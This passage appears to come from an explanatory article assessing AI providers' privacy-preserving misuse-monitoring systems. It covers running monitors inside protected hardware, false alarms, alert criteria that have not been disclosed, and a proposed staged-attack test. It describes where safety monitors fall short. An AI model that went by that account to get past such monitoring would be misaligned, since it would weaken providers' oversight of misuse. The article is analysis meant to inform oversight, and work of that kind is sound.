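Model Vault shows that a provider can give customers evidence that it can't read their prompts. Anthropic's problem is harder because it also wants to find misuse across many requests. Anthropic could run the monitor inside the protected hardware and release only a short alert, but someone would still have to check the monitor's accuracy and investigate false alarms. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges these designs leave unresolved.

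### Independent assessments

The few independent assessments of EFS and PSP rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions. There appears to be no published outside test of how many attacks either system catches.

In CBINEWS, Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner says that designs like PSP may make it easier for banks and health-care companies to adopt AI, but that compliance with the GDPR and HIPAA depends on how a company implements the system. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, is more enthusiastic about EFS and told Pogorelec's readers that its balance of control and safety is "critical to broader adoption". Cisco might use the system, so his praise is closer to a customer endorsement than an independent assessment.

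The DeepLearning.AI article is more critical. It calls the companies' plans "a roadmap, not a guarantee" until they publish their designs, and objects that neither has disclosed exactly what it counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe. The second objection matters even if the privacy protections work perfectly, because customers can't predict which legitimate work will trigger an alert. The article predates the EFS beta and OpenAI's white paper, so its complaint about missing technical details is partly out of date. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on the board of Amazon, which sells Claude.

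Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, warns that PSP is a way to detect misuse, not a forensic record for the customer. A company that needs to reconstruct an incident should therefore also keep its own logs. Security Arsenal similarly says that EFS protects only customers that configure, verify and monitor it.

Legal and AI safety commentary has mostly concerned the earlier policy. Lutkus, a lawyer, wrote about the June rule, and Mowshowitz wrote about the risk report in which Anthropic defended it. Both wrote before EFS existed. A customer in the beta could provide some of the missing evidence by running a test agreed on with Anthropic. It would stage an attack on its own systems across several sessions, then publish whether a Safety Case arrived and how long it took.
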